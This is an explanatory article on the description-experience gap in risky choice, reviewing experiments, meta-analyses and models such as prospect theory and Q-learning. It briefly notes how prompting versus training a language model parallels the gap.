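# Instruction versus experience in learning a choice problem: how each method shapes what a test measures

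## What is the difference between being told about a choice and learning it by experience?

A person can learn about an uncertain choice in two ways. They can read or hear the possible outcomes and their odds, as with a medicine leaflet that lists how common each side effect is, or they can choose repeatedly and estimate the odds from the results. Psychologists and economists call choices based on stated odds decisions from description, and choices based on outcomes the person has experienced decisions from experience. People often choose differently between the same options under these two conditions, and researchers call this difference the description-experience gap.

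The difference between instruction and experience matters when researchers use choices to measure something about the chooser. Animals cannot read instructions, so they learn every choice by experience. A developer can give an AI system the odds in its input or train it on the outcomes. Researchers who compare people with monkeys, or one AI system with another, can therefore mistake a difference in how the subjects learned the problem for a difference between the subjects themselves.

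### One problem in two forms

Research in this area often uses a simple choice problem. Option A pays $4 with a probability of 0.8 and nothing otherwise, while option B pays $3 for sure. Someone who reads this description knows every possible payoff and its probability before choosing.

When people learn the same choice by experience, they see two unlabeled buttons on a computer screen. Four presses of the left button might pay 4, 4, 0 and 4, while three presses of the right button pay 3 each time. No one tells them that the left button has a 0.8 chance of paying 4, or that the right button will always pay 3.

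Hertwig, Barron and colleagues (2004), in *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice*, gave this problem and five others to 100 students at the Technion in Haifa. Half read descriptions of the options, and half learned about them by pressing buttons. The stakes were small, with each point worth two cents and a prize of 4 worth eight cents, but the two groups still chose differently. Among the students who read the descriptions, 36% chose option A, compared with 88% of those who pressed the buttons.

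A choice problem consists of the options, their outcomes and the probabilities of those outcomes. Both groups faced the same problem and the same contingency, which is the actual relation between an action and its outcomes. For example, the left button pays 4 on 80% of presses in the long run, whatever the subject believes. The groups differed only in their source of knowledge. A description gives outcomes and probabilities in words, numbers or symbols, such as a pie chart, before the choice. Experience consists of outcomes met one at a time, from which the subject has to infer the probabilities. Feedback is the outcome that the experimenter shows or pays after a choice. Experiments with described gambles often omit feedback to keep people from learning as they go.

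Researchers usually use expected value as the benchmark for whether a choice is cautious or bold. To calculate it, they multiply each outcome x by its probability p and add up the products.

EV = Σ pᵢxᵢ

Option A has an expected value of 0.8 × $4 + 0.2 × $0 = $3.20 and option B has one of $3, so A earns more over many rounds. A is also riskier, if risk means the variance of the outcomes around their expected value, which *A Meta-Analytic Review of Two Modes of Learning and the Description-Experience Gap* (Wulff, Mergenthaler-Canseco and Hertwig, 2018) describes as the standard definition in economics and psychology. The variance is 2.56 for A and zero for B. Risk preference is a person's leaning towards or away from such variability. When expected values are about equal, people who prefer the more variable option are risk-seeking and those who prefer the less variable one are risk-averse.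 Someone who takes the sure $3 gives up 20 cents of expected value for certainty, which most researchers would read as risk aversion.

In this literature, the 0 in option A counts as a rare event, meaning an outcome with a probability of 20% or less. Hertwig and colleagues admitted that they chose this cutoff "somewhat arbitrarily", and the 0 only just meets it. Other problems in their set had much rarer outcomes, such as a prize of 32 with a probability of 0.025.

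Someone who reads a description of a choice knows the odds, while someone who learns by pressing buttons can only estimate them, even after a thousand presses. The person pressing buttons may not even know all the possible outcomes, since a rare one may not have come up yet. Hadar and Fox (2009), in *Information asymmetry in decision from description versus decision from experience*, criticized the early experiments on this point, because the usual comparison changes what people know as well as how they learn. This is a problem for testing whether the mind treats a learned 20% differently from a stated 20%, but not for studying how people behave without stated odds, where ignorance is part of the condition.

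### The experimental procedures

"Experience" covers several procedures that require different things of the participant. Hertwig and Erev (2009) compare them in *The description–experience gap in risky choice*. All of these procedures use the two-button screen.

In the sampling procedure, participants press either button as often as they like, in any order, for information but no money. When they feel ready, they pick one button for a single draw that pays real money. People tend to stop sampling early. According to *Description- versus experience-based choice*, the median number of samples in such experiments ranges from 11 to 33.

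In the partial-feedback procedure, every press counts toward the participant's pay, and the participant sees only what the pressed button produced. There is no practice phase, and the number of choices is fixed and usually large, for example 400. Pressing the less familiar button may teach the participant something, but it may also cost money. Researchers call this the trade-off between exploration (finding out more about the options) and exploitation (taking the option that looks best so far).

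Full feedback removes the trade-off. Every press still pays, but the screen also shows what the other button would have paid, so the participant can learn about both options while pressing only one.

In a fourth procedure, the experimenter states the problem in full and leaves the description on the screen while the participant chooses repeatedly, with an outcome after each choice. Garcia, Cerrotti and Palminteri (2021), in *The description–experience gap*, call this "description plus experience". They point out that monkey experiments with pie charts or coloured bars also belong in this category, because monkeys have to learn from rewards what these images mean.

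### How the comparison began

Psychologists ran experiments of this kind in the 1950s and early 1960s, under the name "probability learning", to study how people learn the odds of events from trial-by-trial feedback. Hertwig and Erev suggest two reasons why decision researchers then lost interest. First, the experiments were impractical, since behaviour supposedly needed hundreds of trials to settle. Second, researchers had become more interested in expected utility theory, the standard account of rational choice under risk, which replaces amounts of money with their subjective worth but leaves the probabilities unchanged. To show that people violate its axioms, an experimenter must be sure that they know the probabilities, and the simplest way to do this is to state them in the written problem.

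Wulff and colleagues date the turn away from learning to the 1970s. *Prospect Theory* (Kahneman and Tversky, 1979), the paper that did most to shape the study of stated gambles, appeared at the end of that decade. In 1982 the psychologist Busemeyer objected that everyday decisions recur, and that people mostly have to learn the odds from earlier rounds. Economists who studied repeated games and engineers who worked on "bandit" problems (repeated choices among options with unknown payoffs, named after slot machines) also continued to study learning. But stated gambles became the standard method in mainstream research on risky choice. Weber, Shafir and Blais reviewed the human studies in which people chose between a two-outcome gamble and a sure amount of equal expected value. All 226 choice situations they counted used a description.

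Their count appeared in 2004, in one of three papers that reopened the question. In the earliest, *Small feedback‐based decisions and their limited correspondence to description‐based decisions* (2003), Barron and Erev had people choose using only the results of their previous choices. Participants behaved as if rare events counted for less than their probability warranted, whereas Kahneman and Tversky's participants, who read descriptions of the options, had behaved as if rare events counted for more.

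That contrast left the cause unclear, because Barron and Erev's participants had learned from outcomes but had also chosen many times, whereas Kahneman and Tversky's had chosen once. Hertwig and colleagues separated the two differences with the sampling procedure, which gives people experience but only one choice that counts. Their participants' choices were close to those of Barron and Erev's participants on the same six problems, with a correlation of 0.93. Hertwig and colleagues concluded that direct experience, not repetition, was responsible. Six problems are few for estimating a correlation, but the logic of the design is sound. Weber, Shafir and Blais, who had also used sampling, reported that people who must learn from experience choose much as animals do. In their 2004 papers, both groups called for two separate theories of risky choice.

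### A formula for described choices

Each research tradition had its own model ready. For stated gambles the usual one is prospect theory. It keeps the basic recipe of expected value, in which a person multiplies and adds, but it changes both ingredients:

V = Σ w(pᵢ) v(xᵢ)

V is what the whole option is worth to the person. The function v turns an amount of money x into a subjective value, and w turns a probability p into a decision weight, which is how much the outcome influences the choice. A later version in *Advances in Prospect Theory* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1992) computes the weights from cumulative probabilities, but the two versions agree for a gamble that pays either one prize or nothing.

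The value function has one branch for gains and another for losses, both measured from a reference point such as the person's present position:

v(x) = x^ρ for x ≥ 0

v(x) = −λ(−x)^ρ for x < 0

The exponent ρ determines how quickly extra money loses its appeal. With ρ below 1, a prize of 4 is worth less than twice a prize of 2. (Many papers call this exponent α, which has a different meaning in the learning rule below, and allow a separate exponent for losses.) The factor λ represents loss aversion. If it is larger than 1, a loss hurts more than an equal gain pleases. Tversky and Kahneman fitted the model to the choices of 25 graduate students and found a median exponent of 0.88 for both gains and losses, and a median λ of 2.25. In the raw choices, the median student required a possible gain of $202 to accept an even chance of losing $100.

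For the weights, a popular formula comes from Prelec (1998), in *The Probability Weighting Function*, who derived it from axioms:

w(p) = exp(−(−ln p)^γ), with 0 < γ < 1

Here ln is the natural logarithm, exp is its inverse, and γ sets how strongly the curve bends. When γ = 1, the operations cancel and the weight equals the probability. When γ is below 1, small probabilities get weights above their true values and large ones get weights below them. The weight equals the probability at 1/e, about 0.37, for any value of γ. When γ = 0.65, for example, a probability of 0.05 gets a weight of 0.13, and a probability of 0.8 gets a weight of 0.69. Some researchers add a second parameter that raises or lowers the whole curve.

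In the $4 problem, an exponent of 0.88 gives the $4 prize a value of 3.39 and the sure $3 a value of 2.63. If the person used the true probability, option A would be worth 0.8 × 3.39 = 2.71 and would still be preferred. With the weight of 0.69, it is worth only about 2.3, so the person chooses the sure $3. The bend in the value function is therefore too slight to explain the usual choice of B, which depends on the probability weighting. The rare outcome of $0 now has a weight of 0.31 instead of 0.2. When researchers say that people overweight this outcome, they mean that people choose as if it had the larger weight. The weights are inferred from choices, and a person who chooses this way may well know that the chance is exactly 20%.

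### A rule for learned choices

Nobody at the buttons has a p to put into that formula. The standard model of learning from feedback does without one:

Q ← Q + α(R − Q)

Q is the value the learner currently attaches to an option, R is the outcome just received, and the arrow means that the result on the right replaces the old Q. The term in brackets, R − Q, is the prediction error, the difference between the outcome and what the learner expected. The learning rate α, between 0 and 1, sets how much a single outcome changes Q. At α = 1 only the latest outcome counts, while a small α makes Q something like a long-run average. Each option has its own Q, or, in tasks with several situations, each pairing of situation and action does. A separate rule uses these values to make choices, in the simplest case by picking the option with the higher Q.

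Suppose a learner has pressed the left button until that button's Q is 3.2, its true expected value, while the right button's Q is 3. Let α be 0.2. The next press on the left brings a 0, and Q drops to 3.2 + 0.2 × (0 − 3.2) = 2.56. A learner who always chooses the higher value now switches to the right button. Under partial feedback the learner will never return, because it no longer sees what the left button pays and so can't correct the 2.56. Under full feedback it still sees what the left button would have paid, and two 4s in a row raise that button's value to 3.08, enough for the learner to return. An observer who counted the safe choices would call the learner strongly risk-averse under partial feedback and much less so under full feedback, although α, the contingency and the rule are the same and nothing in the rule refers to risk.

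The example exaggerates, since people sometimes go back to a disappointing option. But Hertwig and Erev report that people make more safe choices with partial feedback than with full feedback. They connect this with the "hot-stove effect", named after Mark Twain's remark that a cat that has sat on a hot stove will not sit on a cold one either.

According to Garcia and colleagues, risk preference in prospect theory results directly from how a person distorts the stated amounts and probabilities, and a researcher can read it from ρ, λ and γ. In the learning model, they argue, it results indirectly from how past outcomes affect later choices. To capture more of the differences between people, modellers often give α one value for pleasant surprises and another for unpleasant ones, but the parameters still describe learning, and risk preference is only a consequence of them. Neither model describes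 how the brain works, and Garcia and colleagues note that prospect theory in particular does not specify which mental operations produce the choices it predicts.

### What a test is supposed to measure

In psychology, a construct is a property that a test is supposed to measure, such as risk preference or planning ability. Researchers can't observe constructs directly, so they infer them from behavior. They infer risk aversion, for example, when someone takes the sure $3 in 14 out of 20 problems. Wulff and colleagues describe monetary gambles as the tool for measuring several such constructs, including loss aversion. The inference is fairly direct when the subject has read the odds, but when the subject has learned them from experience, the same 14 safe choices may reflect a dislike of variability, or an unlucky run of zeros combined with a high learning rate.

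Language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, raise the same difficulty in another form. A model produces text using a very large set of numbers, called weights, that training has adjusted. (These are unrelated to the decision weights of prospect theory.) Prompting means giving the model information or instructions in its input without changing its weights, and a prompt that states the $4 problem is a description in the full sense. In-context learning occurs when examples or results in the prompt change how the model handles a task. It also leaves the weights unchanged, and its effect ends when the text is no longer in the input.

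Fine-tuning is further training that changes the weights, using either examples of the desired output or rewards. Training by reward is a form of reinforcement learning, in which a learner tries actions and shifts towards those that have led to reward. The rule for Q is one of the simplest reinforcement learning methods.

An experimenter can also replace the stated probability in the prompt with a list of past outcomes, such as "4, 4, 0, 4". The model then has to estimate the odds from the list, much like a person who learns them by pressing the buttons. But the model receives the whole list at once, its own choices produced none of the outcomes, and its weights don't change.

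## How differently do people choose when outcomes are described and when they are experienced?

Neither format makes people consistently more cautious. Hertwig and colleagues tested six problems, including the choice between a 0.8 chance of $4 and a sure $3, and found large differences in both directions. Twenty-five students faced each problem in each format. The table gives the share who chose the riskier option. Every gamble yields 0 when it does not yield the amount shown.

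| Riskier option | Alternative | Rare event | Described | Experienced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Win 4, probability 0.8 | Win 3 for sure | 0 | 36% | 88% |
| Win 32, probability 0.1 | Win 3 for sure | 32 | 48% | 20% |
| Win 4, probability 0.2 | Win 3, probability 0.25 | 4 | 64% | 44% |
| Win 32, probability 0.025 | Win 3, probability 0.25 | 32 | 64% | 12% |
| Lose 4, probability 0.8 | Lose 3 for sure | 0 | 72% | 44% |
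| Lose 32, probability 0.1 | Lose 3 for sure | −32 | 36% | 72% |

The gambles in the first two rows both have an expected value of 3.2, and the alternative each time is a sure 3. Most students who pressed the buttons chose the first gamble, but most avoided the second. Hertwig and colleagues predicted both results by assuming that people who learn from experience choose as if rare events counted for less than their probability warrants. This makes the first gamble look better, because its rare event is a disappointing 0, and the second look worse, because its rare event is an attractive 32.

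The pattern reverses with losses. When the choice was between a sure loss of 3 and a 0.8 chance of losing 4, 72% of the readers gambled, compared with 44% of those who pressed buttons. The rare event in that choice was losing nothing. When the rare event was a loss of 32, 36% of the readers took the risk, compared with 72% of the button-pressers.

The two groups differed by 36 percentage points on average across the six problems, and the difference was statistically significant in five. In the sixth, a choice between 4 with probability 0.2 and 3 with probability 0.25, the 20-point gap could have arisen by chance. None of these figures is precise, because each group had 25 students per problem and a single student moves the percentage by four points.

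The readers' choices roughly follow the fourfold pattern of risk attitudes, a classic finding with described gambles. People tend to avoid risk when a gain is likely or a loss is unlikely (as when they buy insurance), and to seek it when a gain is unlikely (as when they buy lottery tickets) or a loss is likely. Wulff and colleagues point out that the button-pressers reversed all four parts of this pattern. One part was already weak among the readers, since only 48% of them took the long shot at 32, whereas earlier studies had usually found a majority.

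These reversals can cancel out. If a psychologist used the six problems as a short test of risk-taking and counted risky choices, the readers would average 53% and the button-pressers 47%, and the psychologist might conclude that the format hardly mattered. Experience would appear to increase risk-taking if the test used only problems like the one in the first row, and to reduce it if the test used only problems like the one in the second.

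The size of the gap on a single problem also varies between experiments. The $4 gamble was chosen by 63% of people when Barron and Erev had them choose repeatedly and see the result each time, and by 88% after free sampling in the experiment by Hertwig and colleagues. Among people who read a description, 20% chose it in Kahneman and Tversky's experiment and 36% at the Technion. Both experience figures are higher than both description figures, but estimating the usual size of the effect requires many more problems and people.

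### The average gap

Wulff and colleagues restricted their meta-analysis to the sampling procedure. They asked researchers for their original data on each choice and added an unpublished online replication of the 2004 experiment. This gave them 80 data sets with 45,239 decisions from experience by 4,400 people, along with 31,353 decisions from description by 2,208 people. To estimate the gap, they used only data sets that included both formats, in which people could stop sampling when they liked and researchers did not try to shrink the gap.

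The gap can go either way, so differences in opposite directions would cancel out in a raw average. Researchers have to say in advance which direction counts, and they have done so in two ways.

One way to measure the gap is to consider only the rarest outcome. If that outcome is desirable, such as the prize of 32, a gap exists when readers choose the option containing it more often than people with experience do. If it is undesirable, such as the 0 in the $4 problem, a gap exists when readers choose the option containing it less often. By this measure, the average gap was 9.7 percentage points, and 21 of 33 data sets showed a gap in the expected direction.

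The other method uses cumulative prospect theory, the 1992 version of prospect theory. The researcher uses the model, commonly with the parameters that Tversky and Kahneman estimated, to predict which option people will choose, then counts how many chose it. Those parameters give rare events too much weight, so people who underweight rare events should match the predictions less often. They matched them less often by 13.4 points on average, and the result held in 29 of 35 data sets.

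The two methods made the same prediction for only 67% of the decisions from experience in the pool. They can differ, for example, on a choice between a 0.1 probability of $10 and a sure $5. The method that considers only the rare prize predicts that people who read a description will pick the gamble more often than people who learn from experience. The other method uses Tversky and Kahneman's parameters, which raise the weight of the $10 from 0.1 to about 0.19. The gamble is still worth much less than the sure $5, so the model predicts the safe choice, and a reader's choice of the gamble does not match the prediction.

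Wulff and colleagues call the gap of 10 to 13 percentage points "robust and substantial". By the rare-event method, the odds of choosing the option in question were 1.43 times as high under experience as under description, and by the prospect-theory method they were 1.77 times as high. If half of the people who read a description chose an option, these ratios would mean that about 59% and 64%, respectively, of people with experience chose it. These gaps are much smaller than the 52-point jump in the $4 problem. But a test designer who saw a 10-point difference between two groups would normally want to explain it, and here the only planned difference is how they learned the probabilities.

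Studies that find no effect are sometimes harder to publish, which can inflate the average gap across published studies. Wulff and colleagues found slight signs of this, but correcting for it did not change their conclusions. They also had the impression that journals published results both for and against the gap, because it was controversial from the start. Cubitt, Kopsacheilis and Starmer also accept that some form of gap exists, but call its exact nature unclear, in *An inquiry into the nature and causes of the Description-Experience gap* (2022).

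### When the gap grows and shrinks

The averages combine two kinds of problem in which the size of the gap differed greatly. The gap was about 20 points when one option was safe and the other risky. When both options were risky, it almost disappeared when measured by the rare-event method and was considerably smaller when measured by the prospect-theory method.

This helps to explain why the overall average is so far below the 36 points of 2004. Four of the six original problems had a safe option, but only 28% of the choices in the meta-analysis included one, even though most studies used such problems. Two 2016 studies, *The Reversed Description-Experience Gap* by Glöckner and colleagues and one by Kellen, Pachur and Hertwig, supplied 56% of the choices between two risky options. A different mix of studies would have produced a different average, so neither 9.7 nor 13.4 is a good forecast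 for a particular test.

The gap can occur even when both options are risky. In the 2004 experiment, one of the two largest differences, from 64% to 12%, came from a choice between 32 at 0.025 and 3 at 0.25. Wulff and colleagues suspect that scoring partly explains why the gap nearly disappears in problems with two risky options. These problems often contain two improbable prizes, such as 4 at 0.2 and 3 at 0.25, and the rare-event method considers only the rarer one. They think the prospect-theory method, which weighs both, may be more suitable for these problems.

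Researchers have often studied risk preference with choices between a gamble and a sure amount, as in the older experiments that Weber, Shafir and Blais reviewed. The method of learning matters most in this kind of problem.

Wulff and colleagues also found that the gap was larger for rarer outcomes, but only when one option was safe. It shrank as people worked through a series of problems, although only a few studies had recorded the order. Paying people according to their choices made no detectable difference, so careless answers to hypothetical questions probably don't explain the gap. The gap was larger for problems with losses than for those with gains when measured by the prospect-theory method, but there was no difference by the rare-event method.

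A second meta-analysis, *The description-experience gap* (Viúdez, Keating and Arantes, 2021), extended the comparison to experiments in which people receive a real outcome after every choice. It pooled 31 publications with 5,009 participants. The gap, measured in standard deviations (Cohen's d), was 0.58 with this feedback and 0.35 with sampling. It too found larger gaps for rarer outcomes and for problems with a safe option.

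Their absolute numbers need some caution because, for these comparisons, they averaged the size of each difference and ignored its direction. Two groups of 25 people with identical long-run behavior would still differ a little by chance on almost every problem, and this method counts those differences as part of the gap. This problem casts less doubt on the contrast between feedback and sampling, but the two meta-analyses do not quite agree on that contrast. In a preliminary check of choices between a safe and a risky option, Wulff and colleagues found gaps of similar size under sampling and partial feedback.

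Viúdez and colleagues also compared ways of describing the outcomes. The gap was 0.64 when experimenters stated probabilities in the text and 0.30 when they used another format, such as frequencies ("2 of 10 tickets win") or pie charts. Only 20 comparisons used these other formats. They suggest that many people do not properly understand statements of probability. If so, a psychologist can change the apparent effect of experience just by rewriting the instructions for the group that reads descriptions.

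### A gap without rare events

The original explanation depends on rare events, so the gap should disappear when a gamble's two outcomes are equally likely. Ludvig and Spetch (2011) tested this in *Of Black Swans and Tossed Coins* with University of Alberta students, who each made choices with both described and experienced outcomes.

For the learned choices, the students clicked on coloured doors and saw the result at once. One door always gave 20 points, and another gave 0 or 40 with equal probability. A third door always took 20 points, and a fourth took 0 or 40 with equal probability. For the described choices, the screen offered, for example, "Win 20" or a pie chart that was half "Win 40" and half "Win 0", and the students did not see the outcome of each choice. The options in each pair had the same expected value, so students could not expect to earn more by always gambling or by never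 gambling.

With described options of this kind, people usually avoid risk for gains and seek it for losses, a pattern called the reflection effect. Prospect theory attributes it to a value function that bends for both gains and losses, so that losing 40 feels less than twice as bad as losing 20.

When the students read the options from pie charts, they showed the usual effect: they were risk-averse for gains and risk-seeking for losses. With doors, whose outcomes they had learned, they showed the opposite pattern. Ludvig and Spetch excluded six of the 62 students because they often failed to pick a winning door over a losing one. To compare the formats, the researchers subtracted each remaining student's rate of gambling on gains from the rate on losses. This score differed by 0.60 standard deviations between the two formats.

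An unlucky run of outcomes can't explain this. During the first few visits to each risky door, the computer gave equal numbers of good and bad outcomes. Over the whole experiment, the better outcome came up 51.6% of the time for gains and 50.3% for losses, and neither figure was reliably different from 50%.

Excitement could also have caused the difference, because people who win and lose points after every click may be in a different mood from people who read pie charts. Ludvig and Spetch therefore ran a second experiment with 28 new students, who first learned the doors with feedback and then chose between doors and between pie charts without it. The difference remained, at 0.54 standard deviations. The students still gambled more on gains than on losses when they chose between doors. With pie charts, they gambled more on losses, but not by a statistically reliable amount.

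Choices from description and experience can therefore differ even without rare events. Ludvig and Spetch propose that people may have a separate value curve for experienced outcomes. Konstantinidis, Taylor and Newell (2017) tested a rival account in *Magnitude and incentives*, based on how memory favours extreme outcomes.

The reversal is less dependable than the two Alberta experiments suggest. *An association between prediction errors and risk-seeking* (2021) notes that some studies have reproduced risk-seeking for experienced gains while others have found risk aversion. In *The Impact of Numerical Cognition on Economic Judgments*, Seidler (2025) showed people sequences of numbers and asked for their valuations. They showed the ordinary reflection effect, as people do when they read the odds. They made similar errors when she asked them only to estimate the average of an all-positive or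 all-negative sequence, so some of their apparent risk preference may have come from errors in mental arithmetic.

The conflict may arise because valuing a sequence is a different task from choosing between doors more than a hundred times. The conflict means researchers cannot assume the direction of the experience effect in a new task, even when the odds are 50/50.

### The dispute over loss aversion

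The gambles in the doors experiment are of little use for measuring loss aversion because none could produce both a gain and a loss. Researchers need mixed gambles, such as an even chance of winning 12 or losing 10, which people can decline to get 0. The expected value is 1, so someone who weighs gains and losses equally should accept. If we ignore curvature in the value and weighting functions, a person declines when λ, the weight on losses relative to gains, exceeds 1.2.

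For described gambles, the loss-aversion coefficient λ is usually well above 1, the value at which losses and gains count equally. Brown, Imai and colleagues collected 607 estimates from 150 articles in economics, psychology, neuroscience and other fields, and put the mean between 1.8 and 2.1. Researchers disagree about whether people show similar loss aversion for gambles they learn from experience.

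Garcia and colleagues wrote in 2021 that loss aversion does not apply to decisions from experience. They noted that the value curve in described choices is steeper for losses than for gains, whereas researchers often find the opposite asymmetry in learning, with higher learning rates for pleasant surprises than for unpleasant ones.

Busch and Pachur, of the Technical University of Munich, have since reached nearly the opposite position, after more than one analysis. Their 2024 poster, *Is there a Description-Experience Gap in Loss Aversion*, used six data sets with mixed gambles in both description and experience formats. In most of them, losses counted for more than gains in both formats. The difference between the formats was small (Cohen's d = 0.14), and they could not conclude from the data that it was real. They called for larger studies in which the same people face mixed gambles in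 both formats.

In a conference abstract the following year, Busch and Pachur reported that loss aversion seemed to be higher in decisions from experience. They said the data included all existing sets that allow the comparison, with more than 430 people per condition. The six sets on the poster also total just over 430 people in the description condition, so the firmer result probably reflects a change in the analysis more than new evidence. In *What Drives Loss Aversion Across Learning Contexts in Risky Choice* (2026), they called the difference substantial and reported that a new large-scale study had confirmed it. They ran the study because the older data sets were small and contained few mixed problems. The 2026 abstract gives neither the number of participants nor the size of the effect, so the claim is hard to assess for now.

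Seidler found no evidence of loss aversion in any of her experiments with experienced sequences. Her result fits the view of Garcia and colleagues better than it fits the Munich data.

Part of the disagreement may arise because the researchers use "experience" to mean different things. Garcia and colleagues focus mainly on people who learn from an outcome after every choice, and they describe the asymmetry in terms of learning rates. Busch and Pachur analysed people who sampled freely and then chose once, and they fitted λ to those final choices. A person could learn more from pleasant surprises than from unpleasant ones and still refuse a gamble that might lose money. In their 2025 abstract, Busch and Pachur suggested that uneven learning during sampling might produce the higher λ. If so, λ would partly measure how people had learned about the gamble, as well as how much they minded losing.

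## Why do described and experienced choices differ?

Described and experienced choices differ partly because people who learn by pressing buttons usually stop early, and a short run of outcomes often contains no rare event. But a gap remains even when experimenters remove this problem, and researchers disagree about its cause.

### Small samples

When one option was safe and the other risky, people in the experiments that Wulff and colleagues pooled drew a median of 14 outcomes before choosing. If they split these draws evenly, they saw seven outcomes from the risky option. Suppose this option pays 32 with a probability of 0.1 and otherwise nothing. A single draw misses the 32 with a probability of 0.9, so all seven miss it with a probability of

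0.9⁷ ≈ 0.48

Nearly half of the people would see seven zeros from one button and only 3s from the other. If they then chose the sure 3, a researcher could learn nothing about their attitude to risk, because as far as they know the other button never pays. If the prize had a probability of 0.025, 84% of people would not see it in seven draws.

Small samples do not make rare outcomes look rarer on average. Across many people, the 32 would still make up 10% of all draws. But the individual samples are lopsided: 48% of people see no 32, 37% see one (already 14% of their draws), and 15% see more than one. Wulff and colleagues describe this with the skewness of the binomial distribution, which gives the chances of each number of hits in N independent draws:

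skewness = (1 − 2p) / √(Np(1 − p))

A symmetrical distribution has a skewness of 0. For p = 0.1, the value is about 1.0 after seven draws and 0.27 after 100.

In the pooled data, people missed at least one possible outcome in 36% of the 40,246 choices they made after free sampling. The frequencies they saw matched the true probabilities in only 1% of cases.

People may stop sampling early because a small sample makes the choice look easy. For example, someone who has seen seven zeros from one option and seven 3s from the other has little reason to keep sampling. To test this idea, Wulff and colleagues calculated the difference between the two options' averages as a share of the larger average. The median difference was 19% in the described problems, but about 40% in the samples that people drew.

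The length of the search also depends on mood and stakes. In two reviewed experiments, fearful participants drew about 45 outcomes each time, while happy ones drew 28 in one experiment and 6 in the other. In another study, people drew 33 outcomes instead of 11 when the stakes were ten times higher. A psychologist who compares the risk preferences of two groups after free sampling may therefore find a difference that comes only from how long each group searched.

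Small samples alone do not reproduce the choices in the 2004 experiment by Hertwig and colleagues. If everyone drew seven outcomes from the risky button and then picked the button with the higher average, 52% would choose the gamble with a prize of 32, because seeing the prize even once gives an average of at least 4.6, compared with 3 from the safe button. For the gamble that pays 4 with a probability of 0.8, the average exceeds 3 if at most one of the seven draws is a 0, so 58% would gamble. The students who pressed buttons chose these gambles 20% and 88% of the time. This is a rough check, because people differ in how much they sample, but the differences are large enough that other causes could matter too.

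### What remains when the samples match

Experimenters have tried several ways to bring the frequencies people see closer to the stated probabilities. The table shows the remaining gaps, which Wulff and colleagues collected.

| Method | Remaining gap, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Higher pay, so that people sample more | 13 |
| A fixed, large number of draws, such as 100 | 14.8, 14.8, 19.8 |
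| A fixed, large number of draws without replacement | 18.7, 22.7 |
| A computer that keeps the frequencies near the true probabilities | 26.1, 4.1 |
| Readers get the frequencies that another person sampled | 4.8, 10 |
| Only choices in which the sample happened to match | 3.5 |

The weighted average is 14.8 points, so the gap remains, but the results vary widely. Some of the methods also change the task. If a person never drew the 32, the partner who reads that person's frequencies faces a choice between 0 for sure and 3 for sure. Both take the 3, so the comparison shows no gap. Fixing the number of draws changes the task in another way, because people can no longer decide when they have seen enough.

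Wulff and colleagues avoided these methods by searching the pooled data for choices in which the frequency someone saw came within a tenth of the true probability. They found 3,681, about 9% of the total. Six problems had enough of these choices to compare separately, and five showed a gap in the usual direction. However, a sample can match a probability of 0.1 this closely only if the person drew at least ten outcomes from that option, so the analysis over-represents patient people.

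Cubitt and colleagues controlled the information more tightly. Their participants valued gambles on decks of cards in two colours, with a known payoff for each colour. One group read the percentage of each colour. A second group turned over all 40 cards, knowing that this was the whole deck, and had a record of the cards on the screen. A third group turned over the whole deck but had no record, and a fourth had the record but did not know that it covered the whole deck. A fifth group saw only 18 cards, too few to match the true percentages.

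The gap averaged 9.35 points across the four experience groups, close to the meta-analytic average. Each change that moved the task further from the written percentages widened the gap a little. Only one change, a sample in which the rare colour came up too seldom, had a statistically significant effect by itself.

This is good evidence that sampling error matters, but weaker evidence that it is the only thing that does. People who turned over the whole deck without a record differed from the readers by slightly more than 9.7 points, even though their samples had no sampling error. The difference was not significant (p = 0.12), but with 198 participants split across five groups, the experiment could easily have missed a real effect of that size.

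### Recent outcomes and who ends the search

A person may have seen a rare outcome and still give it little weight because it came early. Recency is the tendency of later outcomes to predict a choice better than earlier ones. The learning rule for Q produces recency. With a learning rate of 0.2, the latest outcome has a weight of 0.2, while the outcome five draws earlier has a weight of about 0.07. Recency therefore reduces the effective size of an already small sample.

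Of 21 published studies, ten found recency, nine found no effect of order, and two found that early outcomes counted for more. Wulff and colleagues found that the effect of order depended on who ended the search. They split each sequence of draws into an earlier and a later part and checked which part better predicted the final choice. When people chose when to stop, the later part predicted the choice better by about 4 to 8 percentage points, depending on how the researchers split the sequence. When the experimenter fixed the number of draws, the researchers found no reliable difference between the parts.

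Forgetting does not explain this well. People usually saw longer sequences when the experimenter set the length, so they had more to forget and should have shown more recency. The rule for Q does not explain it well either, because it predicts the same recency in both cases.

Recency may also result from optional stopping, in which people use what they have just seen to decide whether to continue. Suppose someone presses until one button seems clearly better. The last few outcomes led them to stop, so those outcomes agree with the choice even if the person gives every outcome equal weight. Wulff and colleagues found that people who could stop freely drew more often from their eventual choice near the end of the search, which fits this account. They consider the question open, but note that optional stopping alone cannot make people underweight rare events. If optional stopping is the right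 explanation, recency in these experiments is mostly a by-product of how people search.

Recent outcomes can also have the opposite effect on expectations. After a long run of common outcomes, people may feel that the rare one is due, a pattern called negative recency. Schlegelmilch, Wills and von Helversen, in *Negative Recency in Experience-Based Risky Choice and the Description-Experience Gap*, re-analysed 90 studies in which people first chose from descriptions and later received full feedback. People seemed to overweight rare events when they chose without feedback. This tendency disappeared once they received feedback, and they then showed strong negative recency, which varied with the size of the reward.

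Negative recency cannot by itself explain why people neglect rare events, because someone who thinks a prize is due should be more willing to gamble on it. It may explain why their choices change from trial to trial. Feedback always came after description in these studies, so practice could also explain some of the change.

### Memory for extreme outcomes

Neither small samples nor recency easily explains the result of the doors experiment by Ludvig and Spetch, in which experience reversed the reflection effect. The gambles had equally likely outcomes, and students saw each outcome many times.

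People may remember the largest gain and the largest loss most readily. Someone who remembers winning 40 from a door more readily than getting 0 will find that door attractive, and someone who remembers losing 40 will avoid it. Madan, Ludvig and Spetch, in *The role of memory in distinguishing risky decisions from experience and description*, repeated the doors experiment with 256 students, of whom they kept 238, and added two memory tests at the end. The students reported the first outcome that came to mind for each door, then estimated how often each outcome had occurred.

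The reversal appeared again. With descriptions, students gambled 8.7 percentage points more often on losses than on gains, and with doors they gambled 9.7 points more often on gains. For the risky doors, more students first thought of winning or losing 40 than of 0, and they also judged these extreme outcomes to have been more frequent. Compared with students who first thought of 0, those who first thought of winning 40 gambled on gains 37 points more often, and those who first thought of losing 40 gambled on losses 29 points less often.

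The relationship held after Madan and colleagues controlled for the outcomes each student had seen and the choices each student had made in the described problems. But the memory tests came after the choices, so preferences might have shaped memories. For example, a student who liked the risky door might have paid more attention to its wins. First memories were also related, more weakly, to choices in the described problems, although students had learned the remembered outcomes from doors. Some people may pay more attention to extreme outcomes in any format.

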